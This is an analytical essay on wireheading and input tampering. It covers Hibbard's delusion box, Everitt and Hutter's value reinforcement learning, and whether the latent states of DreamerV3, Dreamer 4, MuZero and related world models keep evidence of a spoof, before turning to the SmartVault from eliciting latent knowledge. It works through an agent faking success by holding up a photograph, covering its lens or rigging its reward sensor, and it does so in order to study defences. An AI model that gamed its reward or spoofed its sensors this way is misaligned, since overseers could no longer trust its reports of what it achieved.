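Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, accepts this analysis for utilities defined on observations. He proposes that the agent instead infer a model of its environment from its history and then compute utility from the states of that model. As an example, Hibbard cares whether two dogs are happy while they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen because he hears no noise, and he judges how well things are going by that belief.

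Let $q$ be the agent's best model of the environment and $z$ a possible history of the model's internal states. The utility of a history $h$ of actions and observations is

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z),$$

the average utility of the internal histories that might lie behind what the agent has seen and done. For the robot, $u_q$ could be 1 when the block is in the bin and 0 otherwise. The utility would then be the probability that the block is in the bin, given the whole history. Hibbard stresses that the history must include actions, because otherwise the agent could not take into account that some of its actions prevent it from observing.

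(Later work on AIXI allows still more general utilities. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a version that optimises any continuous utility function of the history.)

Hibbard's main example has three hidden variables, each true or false:

- $s_t = r_{t-1} \text{ xor } v_{t-1}$ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01;
- $r_t = s_{t-1}$;
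- $v_t = r_{t-1}$.

Here "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent's two sensors normally show $s$ and $v$, and no sensor shows $r$. The agent also has a switch, $b$, which replaces both readings with values the agent chooses, so it is a small delusion box. At every step the agent makes a guess, and its utility is 1 if the guess matches $r$.

The agent learns these rules during a training period, and using the switch helps it do so. With the switch off, the two readings usually follow a cycle that repeats every seven steps. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so something else in the environment must store the position in the cycle. If the agent turns the switch on for a few steps and then off, the cycle usually resumes as though nothing had interrupted it, so the position is not stored in the readings. Hibbard checked 1,458 combinations of simple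 rules and starting values by computer, and only the true rules reproduced the cycle.

A simple proof shows that the trained agent leaves the switch alone. If $p$ is the agent's probability that $r$ is true, its best guess is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Turning the switch on hides $s$ and $v$. At each hidden step, $s$ has a 1% chance of flipping, so $p$ drifts towards 0.5 and the agent's guesses get worse. The switch has no effect on $r$, so turning it on brings no gain to offset this loss. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 with the switch off and 0.5 with it on. Accuracy with the switch off could apparently exceed 0.99, because $r$ is a copy of the $s$ that the agent saw one step earlier, and that would make the loss from turning the switch on even larger.

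In a second example, utility depends on predicting a variable that the agent can normally see. The variable takes a new random value every four steps. An agent that watches it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, which gives an average utility of 0.875. With the delusion box left on, the average falls to 0.5.

### What Hibbard assumes

Both examples need some randomness in the environment. In a deterministic one, an agent with an accurate model could work out the hidden variables without looking, so it would lose nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard points this out in the original paper and replies in the later book that our universe is fundamentally stochastic. Even in the deterministic case, the agent would only be indifferent to the box, whereas Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a positive reason to use it.

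A more serious assumption is that the agent can match the designers' description of what they want to a variable in its learned model. The designers write the utility function before the agent has learned that model, so they cannot name the variable themselves. In the main example, they describe it as "the environment variable that is not observed". Hibbard acknowledges that a description might fit no variable or several, and assumes that some algorithm will do the matching. This is reasonable for a model with three variables, but a realistic specification, such as Hibbard's "when John Smith is healthy", requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its learned model.

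The second example shows how a match could go wrong. Its specification, "the environment variable that is observed", is meant to pick out the hidden variable $s$, but a poor matching procedure might choose the sensor reading, which equals $s$ whenever the switch is off. The agent would then have a utility based on observations again, and could get maximum utility by turning the switch on and setting the reading to agree with its guess. For the bin, the same error would be to match "the block is in the bin" to the part of the model that predicts a frame in which the bin looks full. Researchers have studied this matching problem in neural networks since 2021 as "eliciting latent knowledge".

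Hibbard's approach also requires an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, concedes this but regards inaccuracy as a problem for any agent, because it can cause more urgent problems than self-delusion, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Why spoofing should not raise a calibrated belief

Hibbard's general explanation is that agents with model-based utilities need accurate beliefs and therefore keep observing their environment. This fits the examples, where utility comes from guessing correctly. It fits the bin less well, because the robot's designers want a full bin, and an accurate belief that the bin is empty is worth nothing to them unless the robot acts on it. The robot should still not expect to gain from a spoof, for a more general reason.

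Let $Y$ be 1 if the block ends up in the bin and 0 if not. Let $a$ be a plan and $o$ all the observations that follow. Suppose that the agent scores a plan by how confident it expects to be, at the end, that $Y = 1$. Averaged over what it might observe, that confidence is

$$\sum_o P(o \mid a)\, P(Y = 1 \mid o, a) = \sum_o P(Y = 1, o \mid a) = P(Y = 1 \mid a).$$

The expected posterior (the average of the agent's later beliefs) equals the probability that the plan succeeds. An agent can raise it by choosing a plan that is more likely to put the block in the bin, but not by choosing one that is only more likely to look successful.

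In the earlier bin example, where carrying the block works 70% of the time, this changes which plan scores higher.

| Plan | Score from the frame alone | Expected belief in success |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the block | 0.69 | 0.7 |
| Hold up the photograph | 0.94 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the agent knows what its plan was and how a photograph placed in front of a camera affects the image, so its belief stays at 0 even when the frame looks full.

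In a subtler spoof, the agent carries the block and covers the lens just before letting go, so it never sees whether the block fell in. Its final belief in success is then always 0.7. If it looks, its belief is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, which also averages 0.7, so covering the lens hides failures without improving the average score.

This result depends on the score being proportional to the belief. Suppose a better gripper raises the chance of success to 90%. Suppose also that the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its belief exceeds 0.85, the threshold that PAKT applies to its classifier. An agent that looks earns the reward 90% of the time, while one that covers the lens always has a belief of 0.9 and so always earns it. The threshold gives the agent a reason not to look, even though its beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

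Philosophers have discussed the same argument in connection with wishful thinking. Salow (2018), in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, considers someone who wants evidence of being popular, whether or not it is true, and so asks only admirers. This doesn't work if the person remembers choosing whom to ask. Admirers tend to say nice things whether or not the person is popular, so their compliments are weak evidence, and a lukewarm answer from one of them is worse news than it would be from a stranger. Salow's version, like the equation above, holds for each action separately.

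Salow sets aside two kinds of case that matter for artificial agents. First, people can mislead themselves if they forget how they arranged the evidence, for example by asking a friend to praise them in a year and then forgetting the request. A world model can be misled in the same way if its latent state no longer encodes the photograph when the frame arrives. Second, the argument doesn't apply when the action is itself evidence about the question, as when someone who wonders about their risk of lung cancer decides whether to smoke. The robot's actions are supposed to affect success, so its expected belief equals the chance of success under the chosen plan and differs from plan to plan. Everitt and colleagues later proposed rewards based on the agent's beliefs about the state, a natural application of this idea.

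### When the model leaves the spoof out

The equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities, including wrong ones. Suppose that the robot's world model has no concept of a photograph and attributes every full-looking frame to a full bin. It has learned from experience that a certain arm movement produces such a frame 95% of the time. It can represent this only by concluding that the movement puts the block in the bin 95% of the time. Its expected belief in success is then 0.95, equal to its own estimate of the plan's chance of success, so the photograph scores higher than carrying the block, which scores 0.7. The photograph's real chance of success is 0, but the agent has no way to detect the error.

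A model can also assign accurate probabilities before an observation and then update on it incorrectly. Das's *The Value of Biased Information* gives the example of someone about to look at a wall. They are 99% confident that it is red and allow a 1% chance that it is white under a red light, so it will look red either way. If they treat "it looks red" as "it is red", their confidence rises to 100% whatever the colour of the wall, and they could have predicted this before looking. If they update only on the fact that it looks red, their confidence stays at 99%. A reward head that treats "the bin looks full" as "the bin is full" makes the same mistake as the person who becomes certain, even if the rest of the agent correctly represents the photograph. The world model could put the plan's chance of success at 0 before the agent acts, and the head would still score the predicted frame near 1.

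*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes another failure, in which a model treats the agent's own choice as evidence. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The training data come from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. A model trained on these data correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize. But when an agent uses the model to choose for itself, the model treats whichever box the agent picks as the one with the prize, and predicts success with certainty when the true chance is one half. Something similar could happen with the bin if human operators had only ever covered the camera after a successful trial. The model might learn that a covered camera is a sign of success, and the planner would then cover it.

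In Hibbard's example, the agent avoids the first of these failures because it turns the switch on and off during training and sees the cycle resume. The robot would need a comparable experience, such as holding up the photograph, taking it away and finding the bin empty. Without such an observation, a model in which the photograph shows the bin's real contents may fit the data as well as a correct one.

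### Reward as evidence about what the designers want

Hibbard's agent has a known utility function but may be uncertain about the state. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead study an agent that is uncertain which utility function its designers have in mind and treats the reward it observes as evidence about that function. The designers therefore don't have to write down a utility function in advance. Everitt and Hutter consider that requirement the main drawback of Hibbard's proposal, especially when the agent's representation of the state is as hard to interpret as a neural network's.

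In this model, a person or program observes the state $s$ and gives the reward $u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent sees this reward only after a function $d_s$ is applied to it, which represents any changes the agent has made to its reward sensor. The agent has a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions. When it observes a reward $r$ in state $s$, it discards every function for which $u(s) \neq r$.

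By itself, this does not help. All the remaining utility functions give the state a utility of $r$, so the agent's expected utility is also $r$, and it chooses actions exactly as an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent would. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with chess. The agent can keep the game in a neutral position or lose it. It knows that the neutral position is worth 0, and it thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that losing is worth +1. Losing therefore has an expected utility of −1/3, and the agent should avoid it. Instead, it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor to show +1. It then takes the +1 as proof that the designers wanted it to lose, so it expects a utility of 1.

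Their solution is to restrict which actions the agent may consider. The agent has two ways to predict the reward in a state. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that its sensor will show $r$, and

$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u:\,u(s) = r} C(u)$$

is the probability that the state's true utility is $r$. With a working sensor, these should agree. The agent may take an action only if they agree for every reward and for every state to which the action might lead. In the lost position, the fixed sensor will show +1 with certainty, so $B(+1 \mid s) = 1$, but $C(+1 \mid s)$ is only 1/3. The condition therefore forbids this action.

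For permitted actions, the agent's expected posterior over utility functions equals its prior:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r \mid u, s)}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u).$$

This applies the argument of the previous pages to values. The agent can still use the reward it receives to learn what its designers want, but it cannot plan to shift its beliefs towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter compare this to opening a fridge, where seeing milk inside should affect what you believe but deciding to look should not. Their example of self-delusion is looking in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

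They tested the idea on a toy problem with 20 states, each combining one of five states of the world with one of four sensor behaviors: working, reversed, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. The reinforcement-learning agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. With most settings, the condition restricted the other agent to states with a working sensor.

A designer who uses this condition only has to compare two of the agent's predictions, not list the actions that count as spoofs. But those predictions have to agree whenever the sensor works, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to ensure this outside small problems. In their experiment, they derived $C$ from $B$ using two states in which they knew the sensor was working. They also analyse only a single action followed by a single reward.

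*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses another chess example to show that longer interactions create further difficulties. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so its expected reward function stays the same. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend the stronger requirement that the reward function depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change.

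An appendix to Everitt and Hutter's paper describes a problem that remains even if the agent obeys their condition, and that also affects Hibbard's approach. The full state includes the sensors, so a utility function on states can assign high utility to a rigged sensor. Such a function agrees with every reward the agent observes, faked or genuine, so no amount of reward data can rule it out. The problem disappears if all the candidate utility functions ignore the sensors, and it is small if they nearly do. If they don't, Everitt and Hutter suggest, the agent's prior may still give the troublesome functions too little weight to affect its choices.

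## What a learned latent state keeps about a spoof

Hibbard's agent avoids the delusion box because it computes utility from its inferred model of the world rather than its sensor readings. In a robot that plans with a learned world model, the closest equivalent to that inferred model is the latent state, whose contents depend on how the network was trained. Everitt and colleagues work out what such a state would have to contain, and how a reward function would have to use it, for faked input to earn no reward.

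### Rewards on histories and on beliefs

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent pushes diamonds and rocks around a grid. It should earn a point for each diamond in a goal area and lose one for each rock. In the version with faked input, the agent and its reward function share a view of only four tiles near the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, and stepping on another adds a fake rock. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to little pictures that the agent tapes to its camera lens, because the fakes stay in view as the agent moves. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent earns the most by filling its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

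One remedy is a history-based reward function, which takes in every observation and action so far, so it can check exactly which policy the agent has followed. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, the designers can reward the agent only for as long as it follows that policy. In the grid, this means rewarding the agent for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. For the bin, it would mean rewarding the arm only for one approved sequence of movements.

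This proves that a suitable reward function exists, but Everitt and colleagues admit that it would be useless in practice, because anyone who could write it could program the policy directly. A useful function would recognise a completed task however the agent completed it. The proof shows that the history can contain enough information to do this, but not that a network would learn to use it.

Hibbard proposed the other remedy, a belief-based reward function, which takes the agent's belief state as input. A belief state contains no more information than the history it summarises, so any reward function it supports could also be computed from the full history. But it is compact and already contains what the agent uses to plan. Everitt and colleagues allow the belief state to be the internal state of a recurrent neural network, so a reward head that reads a latent state is a belief-based reward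 function. Such a function prevents input tampering if two conditions hold.

The reward function must interpret belief states correctly. One world model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour with the second. The same can happen within a single agent if further training changes how its model encodes beliefs. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can earn reward by getting into them, even when the beliefs are accurate.

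(An agent that expects its model to change may also have an incentive to prevent the change, since its later self would pursue something else. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current model will choose all its future actions. PlaNet's planner already works this way.)

Second, the belief state must represent whether the task has succeeded. Training a model to predict future observations encourages it to represent this only if some possible future observation would reveal it. The grid meets this condition because the agent's view starts out clear, and the agent can clear it again by adding a fifth fake. A model that tracks the real diamonds will therefore better predict what appears next. The bin example also meets it, since the photograph might fall down or somebody might take it away.

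Everitt and colleagues ask only whether a revealing observation is possible. For a trained network, it also matters how often one occurs in the training data and whether the resulting error can change what the network stored earlier, both of which depend on the architecture.

### Two facts in DreamerV3's latent state

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with one set of settings. Its latent state consists of a memory $h_t$ and a code $z_t$. The agent computes the memory from the previous latent state and action, without the current observation $o_t$. The encoder then uses the memory and the current observation to produce a distribution $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, and the code is a random sample from it. A second network, the dynamics predictor, predicts the code from the memory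 alone, as a distribution $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.

At each time step, the world model's training loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + \mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}},$$

where

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(o_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(r_t \mid h_t, z_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\,]\big),$$

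$$\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\ \mathrm{KL}[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t) \,\|\, \mathrm{sg}(p(z_t \mid h_t))\,]\big).$$

Here $c_t$ records whether the episode continues. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution predicts samples from the first, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The stop-gradient operator, sg, makes the training algorithm treat its contents as fixed.

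All of these terms influence the latent state, in different ways:

- The three parts of $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ push $h_t$ and $z_t$ to contain whatever helps to rebuild the frame, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. The first part is the reconstruction loss.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ cannot change the code it is trying to predict. It improves the dynamics predictor and, through $h_t$, pushes earlier latent states to keep whatever helps to predict later codes.
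- $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ makes the codes easier to predict, which can mean leaving out unpredictable details.

DreamerV3 also learns to estimate future reward from recorded experience, and this estimate influences the latent state too. But when Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks, they found that the agent's performance depended mainly on the reconstruction loss.

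Now suppose the arm hangs the photograph on a hook in front of the lens and moves out of view. The latent state could then contain two facts, that the frame shows a full bin and that the arm hung up a photograph a few seconds ago.

The reconstruction loss requires the latent state to represent how the bin looks at every step, because the decoder could not draw the bin without that information. The state must also represent the photograph while it is being moved to the hook, because the decoder has to draw it. Once the photograph fills the view perfectly, the decoder has to draw an ordinary full bin. Information about the photograph on the hook doesn't improve that drawing, so the loss doesn't require the state to keep it.

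The second fact is useful only for predicting later events. If the photograph falls and the frame shows an empty bin, a model that remembered the photograph will have a lower prediction error. Training propagates the error at that step back through the earlier latent states to the frames in which the photograph was visible. So $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ is the main term that trains the model to remember a spoof, unless the rewards themselves distinguish it from a real success.

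Other sensors can give the latent state a clue to the spoof, even if it keeps no memory of earlier steps. If the arm has to hold the photograph in place and the observations include joint readings, as they did in DayDreamer, the model has to reconstruct the arm's unusual pose at every step. The clue disappears if the photograph hangs on a hook, because the arm no longer has to hold it.

### How much the memory is worth

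A simple calculation shows how much remembering the photograph improves prediction. Suppose each training episode fits into one training sequence and ends with a full-looking bin, and that 1% of these bins are fake. Suppose also that in 10% of episodes, whether real or fake, something later tests the view, such as a person moving the camera.

A model that has forgotten how the bin came to look full can do no better than to give a fake a probability of 0.01. When a test exposes a fake, its surprise is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$ nats, and when a test confirms a real success, its surprise is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ nats. A model that remembers the photograph avoids both. Its average saving per episode is

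$$0.1 \times (0.01 \times 4.6 + 0.99 \times 0.01) \approx 0.0056 \text{ nats}.$$

This is the most an ideal predictor can save, because the latent state might already contain some of the information. If nothing confirms real successes, and the only evidence of a spoof is that a tenth of the photographs fall, the saving drops to about 0.0047.

The image term in the loss is far larger. In Minecraft, DreamerV3 receives images of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. If the decoder is off by 0.02 on each number, on a scale from 0 to 1, half the summed squared error is about 2.5 per frame, or about 157 over the 64-step sequences DreamerV3 trains on. Cutting that error by 1% would therefore reduce the loss about 280 times as much as remembering the photograph would.

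That comparison doesn't prove that the network will forget, because a network with spare capacity can still learn from small gradients, and $h_t$ might retain information about the photograph by accident. But examples would be scarce. Only one episode in 1,000 contains an exposed fake, so at 16 sequences per batch, one appears about every 62 training steps.

Three details of DreamerV3 change the estimate:

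- The maximum in $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ means that surprises below 1 nat have no effect on training. If nothing else about the revealing frame is surprising, this reduces the saving to about 0.0036 nats. It also means that training stops pushing once the model gives an exposed fake a probability of about 37%, since $-\ln 0.37 \approx 1$.
- The dynamics predictor treats the parts of the code $z_t$ as independent of one another, given $h_t$. If exposing the fake changes ten parts, the model pays for the same surprise up to ten times, which could raise the saving to about 0.06.
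- Gradients do not flow between training sequences. If the photograph falls more than 64 steps after the arm hung it up, the error cannot reach the frames that showed it. At 20 steps per second, the rate in Minecraft, 64 steps last 3.2 seconds.

The estimate also depends on how common spoofs are. DreamerV3 learns from its own experience, so an agent that discovers the photograph will fill its training data with examples of it. If half the full-looking bins were fake and the other assumptions stayed the same, remembering would save about 0.069 nats, roughly 12 times as much. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings, like Dreamer 4, does not add these examples to its training data.

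If no later observation ever exposes a spoof, knowing whether the bin is full does not reduce the model's prediction error at all, however common spoofs are. The model can predict every future frame perfectly without that information. This is a numerical example of Everitt and colleagues' second condition, and more data of the same kind would not help the model learn whether the bin is full.

Some indirect evidence suggests that DreamerV3's latent state falls short of a full belief state. Benfeghoul and colleagues adjusted $h_t$ in trained DreamerV3 agents before each action to make the agents' imagined futures less uncertain. This improved both the reconstructed images and the agents' performance in three-dimensional navigation tasks. Looking further ahead helped more in partially observable environments, but not in a fully observable Atari game. However, the adjustment uses no stored frames,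 so it could not restore the memory of a photograph that the latent state had lost entirely.

### A reward head that can look back

Dreamer 4 stores the past differently. Hafner and colleagues train it in three phases, and the reward loss affects only part of the model.

In the first phase, a network called the tokenizer learns to compress video frames into latent vectors by rebuilding frames from which random patches are missing. Its loss is

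$$\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}} + 0.2\,\mathcal L_{\text{LPIPS}},$$

the squared pixel error plus a measure of how different two images look. The designers then freeze the tokenizer. A transformer, a network that can consult many earlier inputs directly, learns to predict the latent vectors of future frames from noisy versions of them and from the actions.

The second phase adds "agent tokens", extra positions in the transformer that receive a description of the task. If $g_t$ is the transformer's output at these positions, the added loss is

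$$-\sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p(a_{t+n} \mid g_t) - \sum_{n=0}^{8} \ln p(r_{t+n} \mid g_t).$$

The reward head takes $g_t$ as input and predicts the rewards for the current step and the next eight. Agent tokens can attend to the images and actions, but nothing else in the transformer can attend to the agent tokens, so the task description can't directly affect the predicted video. The reward loss can still change the transformer's weights, because this phase fine-tunes them while continuing to train on video prediction.

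In the third phase, the agent trains inside the world model, and only the policy and the value estimate change. The encoding stays fixed, so further training cannot create a mismatch between the latent state and the reward head, as it could if the world model kept learning.

This design makes it easier to retain information about a spoof. Dreamer 4's agent tokens can attend to the frames in which the arm hung up the photograph, so the reward head doesn't rely on a single vector, updated at every step, to preserve that information. In this respect the head resembles a history-based reward function, but its history is short. In Minecraft, the context covers 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, and Hafner and colleagues report that the model's consistency over time is limited to that length. With a context of that length, the frames showing the arm hanging up the photograph would be gone ten seconds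 later.

If the photograph has a faint glare covering a few pixels, the tokenizer may leave it out, because omitting it adds almost nothing to the image error. The reward loss cannot correct this because the tokenizer is frozen. In DreamerV3, the reward loss does reach the encoder, so reward labels that distinguished fakes from real successes could train the encoder to keep the glare.

### Models that do not rebuild the frame

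Reconstruction makes the latent state represent everything that takes up many pixels, whether or not it matters. Havens, Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of a maze with a television in it, where a model that has to predict every image will learn about the programmes. In *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019), they instead trained a latent state only to predict rewards several steps ahead. In one test, the agent observed up to 15 pendulums but earned reward for swinging up only one of them. As they added irrelevant pendulums, their model's reward predictions got worse much more slowly than those of a model trained to predict the whole state.

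They also proved that if the average squared error of such a model's predicted rewards over $H$ steps is at most $\epsilon^2$ on every trajectory, an optimal plan in the model comes within $2\epsilon\sqrt H$ of the best possible total reward. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, and "best possible" refers to the rewards in the training data. If a program assigns those rewards by looking at the camera image, the best possible plan may be to use the photograph, and the planner is then guaranteed to earn about as much reward as that plan would.

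Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, applied the same general idea to DreamerV3. Writing $u_t$ for the whole latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ and $e_t$ for the encoded frame, their prediction loss is

$$-\ln p(r_t \mid u_t) - \ln p(c_t \mid u_t) - \ln p(R^\lambda_t \mid u_t) - \ln p(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, u_{t-1}) - \ln p(o_t \mid \mathrm{sg}(u_t)).$$

The third term predicts $R^\lambda_t$, an estimate of the total future reward, and the fourth predicts the action the agent has just taken. The last term still trains a decoder, but the stop-gradient prevents this training from affecting the latent state. MuDreamer keeps both KL terms, with weights of 0.95 and 0.05. When Burchi and Timofte replaced the backgrounds of control tasks with unrelated real videos, MuDreamer picked out the relevant details better than DreamerV3, which focused on the background.

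MuZero, the agent in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), goes further. It is a value-equivalent model, meaning that it learns to predict only rewards, values and policies. Starting from one encoded observation, it imagines $K$ steps ahead, and its main loss has the form

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \big(\ell^{\text{reward}}_k + \ell^{\text{value}}_k + \ell^{\text{policy}}_k\big).$$

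All three terms affect the latent state, but none compares it with an image or a later latent state. According to the paper, the latent state need not contain enough information to rebuild the observation and need not match the environment's true state.

The table shows which kinds of training affect the latent state in each agent.

| What the model learns to predict | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 | MuDreamer | MuZero |
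|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current frame | Yes | Tokenizer only | No | No |
| Later latent states | Yes | Transformer only | Yes | No |
| Reward | Yes | Transformer only | Yes | Yes |
| Future total reward | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Actions | No | Transformer only | Yes | Yes |

If a model is trained without reconstruction, whether its latent state keeps information about the photograph depends mostly on the rewards. Suppose again that 1% of full-looking bins are fake, but that a person looks into the bin at the end of every episode and sets the reward by what they find. Keeping that information then lowers the reward-prediction loss by $0.01 \times 4.6 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.056$ nats per episode, ten times as much as before, and the loss has no image term to compete with this gain.

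If the reward is computed from the camera image, the photograph gets the same reward as a real success for as long as it stays up. Telling the two apart helps predict the reward only because the reward will drop if the photograph falls. If it never falls, and the agent and its planner then behave the same way in both cases, MuZero can map the photograph and the full bin to the same latent state without increasing its loss. No reward head could then separate them, however good its labels were. MuDreamer might do slightly better because it is also trained to identify actions, and an arm holding up a photograph probably moves differently from one that has just dropped a block.

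Everitt and colleagues cite MuZero when they suggest that a recurrent network's internal state could serve as a belief state. But their second condition concerns models that predict observations, and MuZero predicts rewards instead. Training therefore encourages its latent state to represent the contents of the bin only if a later reward or the best action depends on them.

A latent state can also contain information that training did not require. Burchi and Timofte's decoder produced accurate images many steps into the future, although it had no influence on what the latent state contained. So we can tell from the losses which facts a model must keep, but we need an experiment to find out what else a particular model has kept.

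Instead of reconstructing frames, *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) trains the memory to predict the encoder's representation of the next frame. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three ways of training a Dreamer agent before it learns a task: rebuilding the frame, matching the latent state to the encoded current frame, and predicting the encoded next frame. Matching the current frame, like reconstruction, requires the latent state to represent what the frame shows. Predicting the next frame can also favour remembering the photograph. But the network that makes this prediction receives all the earlier latent states, so it could use the ones from when the photograph was visible. The current latent state, which a reward head usually reads, would then have less need to contain that memory.

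In the same study, a stop-gradient prevents task rewards from shaping the world model during this first stage of training, so the rewards train only a separate predictor. Even perfectly accurate reward labels therefore could not train the latent state to keep evidence of a spoof.

### What reward training changed in two recent models

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested how much a reward loss changes a large world model. They used a model with 350 million parameters that follows Dreamer 4's design and trained it on simulated control tasks with accurate reward labels. They then trained two copies for another 30,000 steps, one with a reward head that sent its gradients back into the transformer and one with no reward training.

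Hansen and Wang saw no significant difference between the two copies on average over 200 tasks. The predicted video improved on repeating the last frame by 3.14 decibels with reward training and 3.01 without. A measure of how much the predictions depended on the agent's actions was 1.62 with reward training and 1.67 without.

In these results, reward training neither helped nor harmed video prediction, but it may still have changed the parts of the latent state that matter for spoofs. Remembering a photograph would improve only the few predictions in which the photograph comes down, so it would barely affect an average over 200 tasks. The experiment included no spoofs and did not measure what a reward head could read from the latent state. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their findings extend to real robots and partial observability.

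Another of their findings may matter more for the bin. When the tokenizer receives a scene unlike those in its training data, it sometimes represents the closest familiar scene instead. For example, it can encode an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a training maze. If a robot's tokenizer had no photographs in its training data, it might encode a clumsy photograph of a full bin as an ordinary full bin. The fake would then not need to look perfect, because the encoder would remove its flaws. On ten unfamiliar tasks, the tokenizer's reconstruction quality was 17 decibels, compared with 38 on familiar ones. Further training that included 50 recorded episodes per task raised it to 38, so training on examples of photographs might fix this particular problem.

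Their model also has a much shorter context than Dreamer 4 has in Minecraft. It processes 24 frames at a time, or 1.6 seconds of video. The earliest frames showing the photograph would leave the context almost as soon as the arm let go of it.

Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDreamer*, started from the same pretrained model and tried to separate the information that matters for reward from the rest. They kept the tokenizer frozen and re-encoded each of its latent vectors $v_t$ as a new vector $w_t$ with four groups of numbers. Each group is meant to hold information that is either relevant or irrelevant to reward, and that the agent either can or cannot control. The training loss is

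$$\mathbb E\,\lVert Q(w_t) - v_t \rVert^2 + 0.1\;\mathbb E\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(w^R_t),\, r_t\big).$$

In the first term, a network $Q$ rebuilds the tokenizer's vector from all four groups. In the second term, a reward predictor $f$ takes only $w^R_t$ as input, the two groups meant to be relevant to reward. CE is the cross-entropy between the predictor's output and the actual reward.

To test the separation, Jha and colleagues replayed identical episodes of two tasks against different backgrounds, which changed the images but not the rewards. In the new encoding, 79% of the change fell in the reward-irrelevant groups for one task and 74% for the other, compared with 44% and 46% in the corresponding parts of the tokenizer's own vectors. Planning scores also rose from 0.175 to 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is an expert's. On six altered versions of familiar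 tasks, they rose from 0.246 to 0.307, although the new model did worse on the three that changed a maze's layout. Jha and colleagues report no significance tests.

This test changes the image, through the background, but keeps the outcome the same. A spoof such as a photograph does the reverse. Jha and colleagues say they did not test whether information that affects reward stays in the groups meant for it. Their loss does not penalise reward information in the other two groups, and the reward head they use for planning takes all four groups as input, so the separation does not limit what the planner responds to.

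If a later version restricted the planner's reward head to the reward-relevant groups, the source of the labels would matter even more. When the labels come from inspecting the bin, a glare or visible edge on the photograph predicts a lower reward, so training would favour storing it where the head can read it. If the labels came from the camera image instead, the glare would have no effect on reward, and the model would tend to store it, like a change of background, in the groups that the head cannot read.

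## Whether the reward head learns the outcome or its appearance

Suppose the world model is well trained, and its latent state encodes both that the frame shows a full bin and that a photograph is hanging in front of the lens. The reward head may still use only the first fact. It learns from labelled examples, and if the photograph never affected a label, a head that responds only to how the bin looks will fit those examples perfectly.

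Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analyse this problem through a thought experiment about a building called the SmartVault.

### The SmartVault

An AI operates the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for a person to run. The core of the AI is a predictor that uses camera observations and a possible sequence of actions to predict the video the camera will record. People judge predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted videos this model scores highly. Some of those actions stop a thief, but others swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, producing a video that looks just as good.

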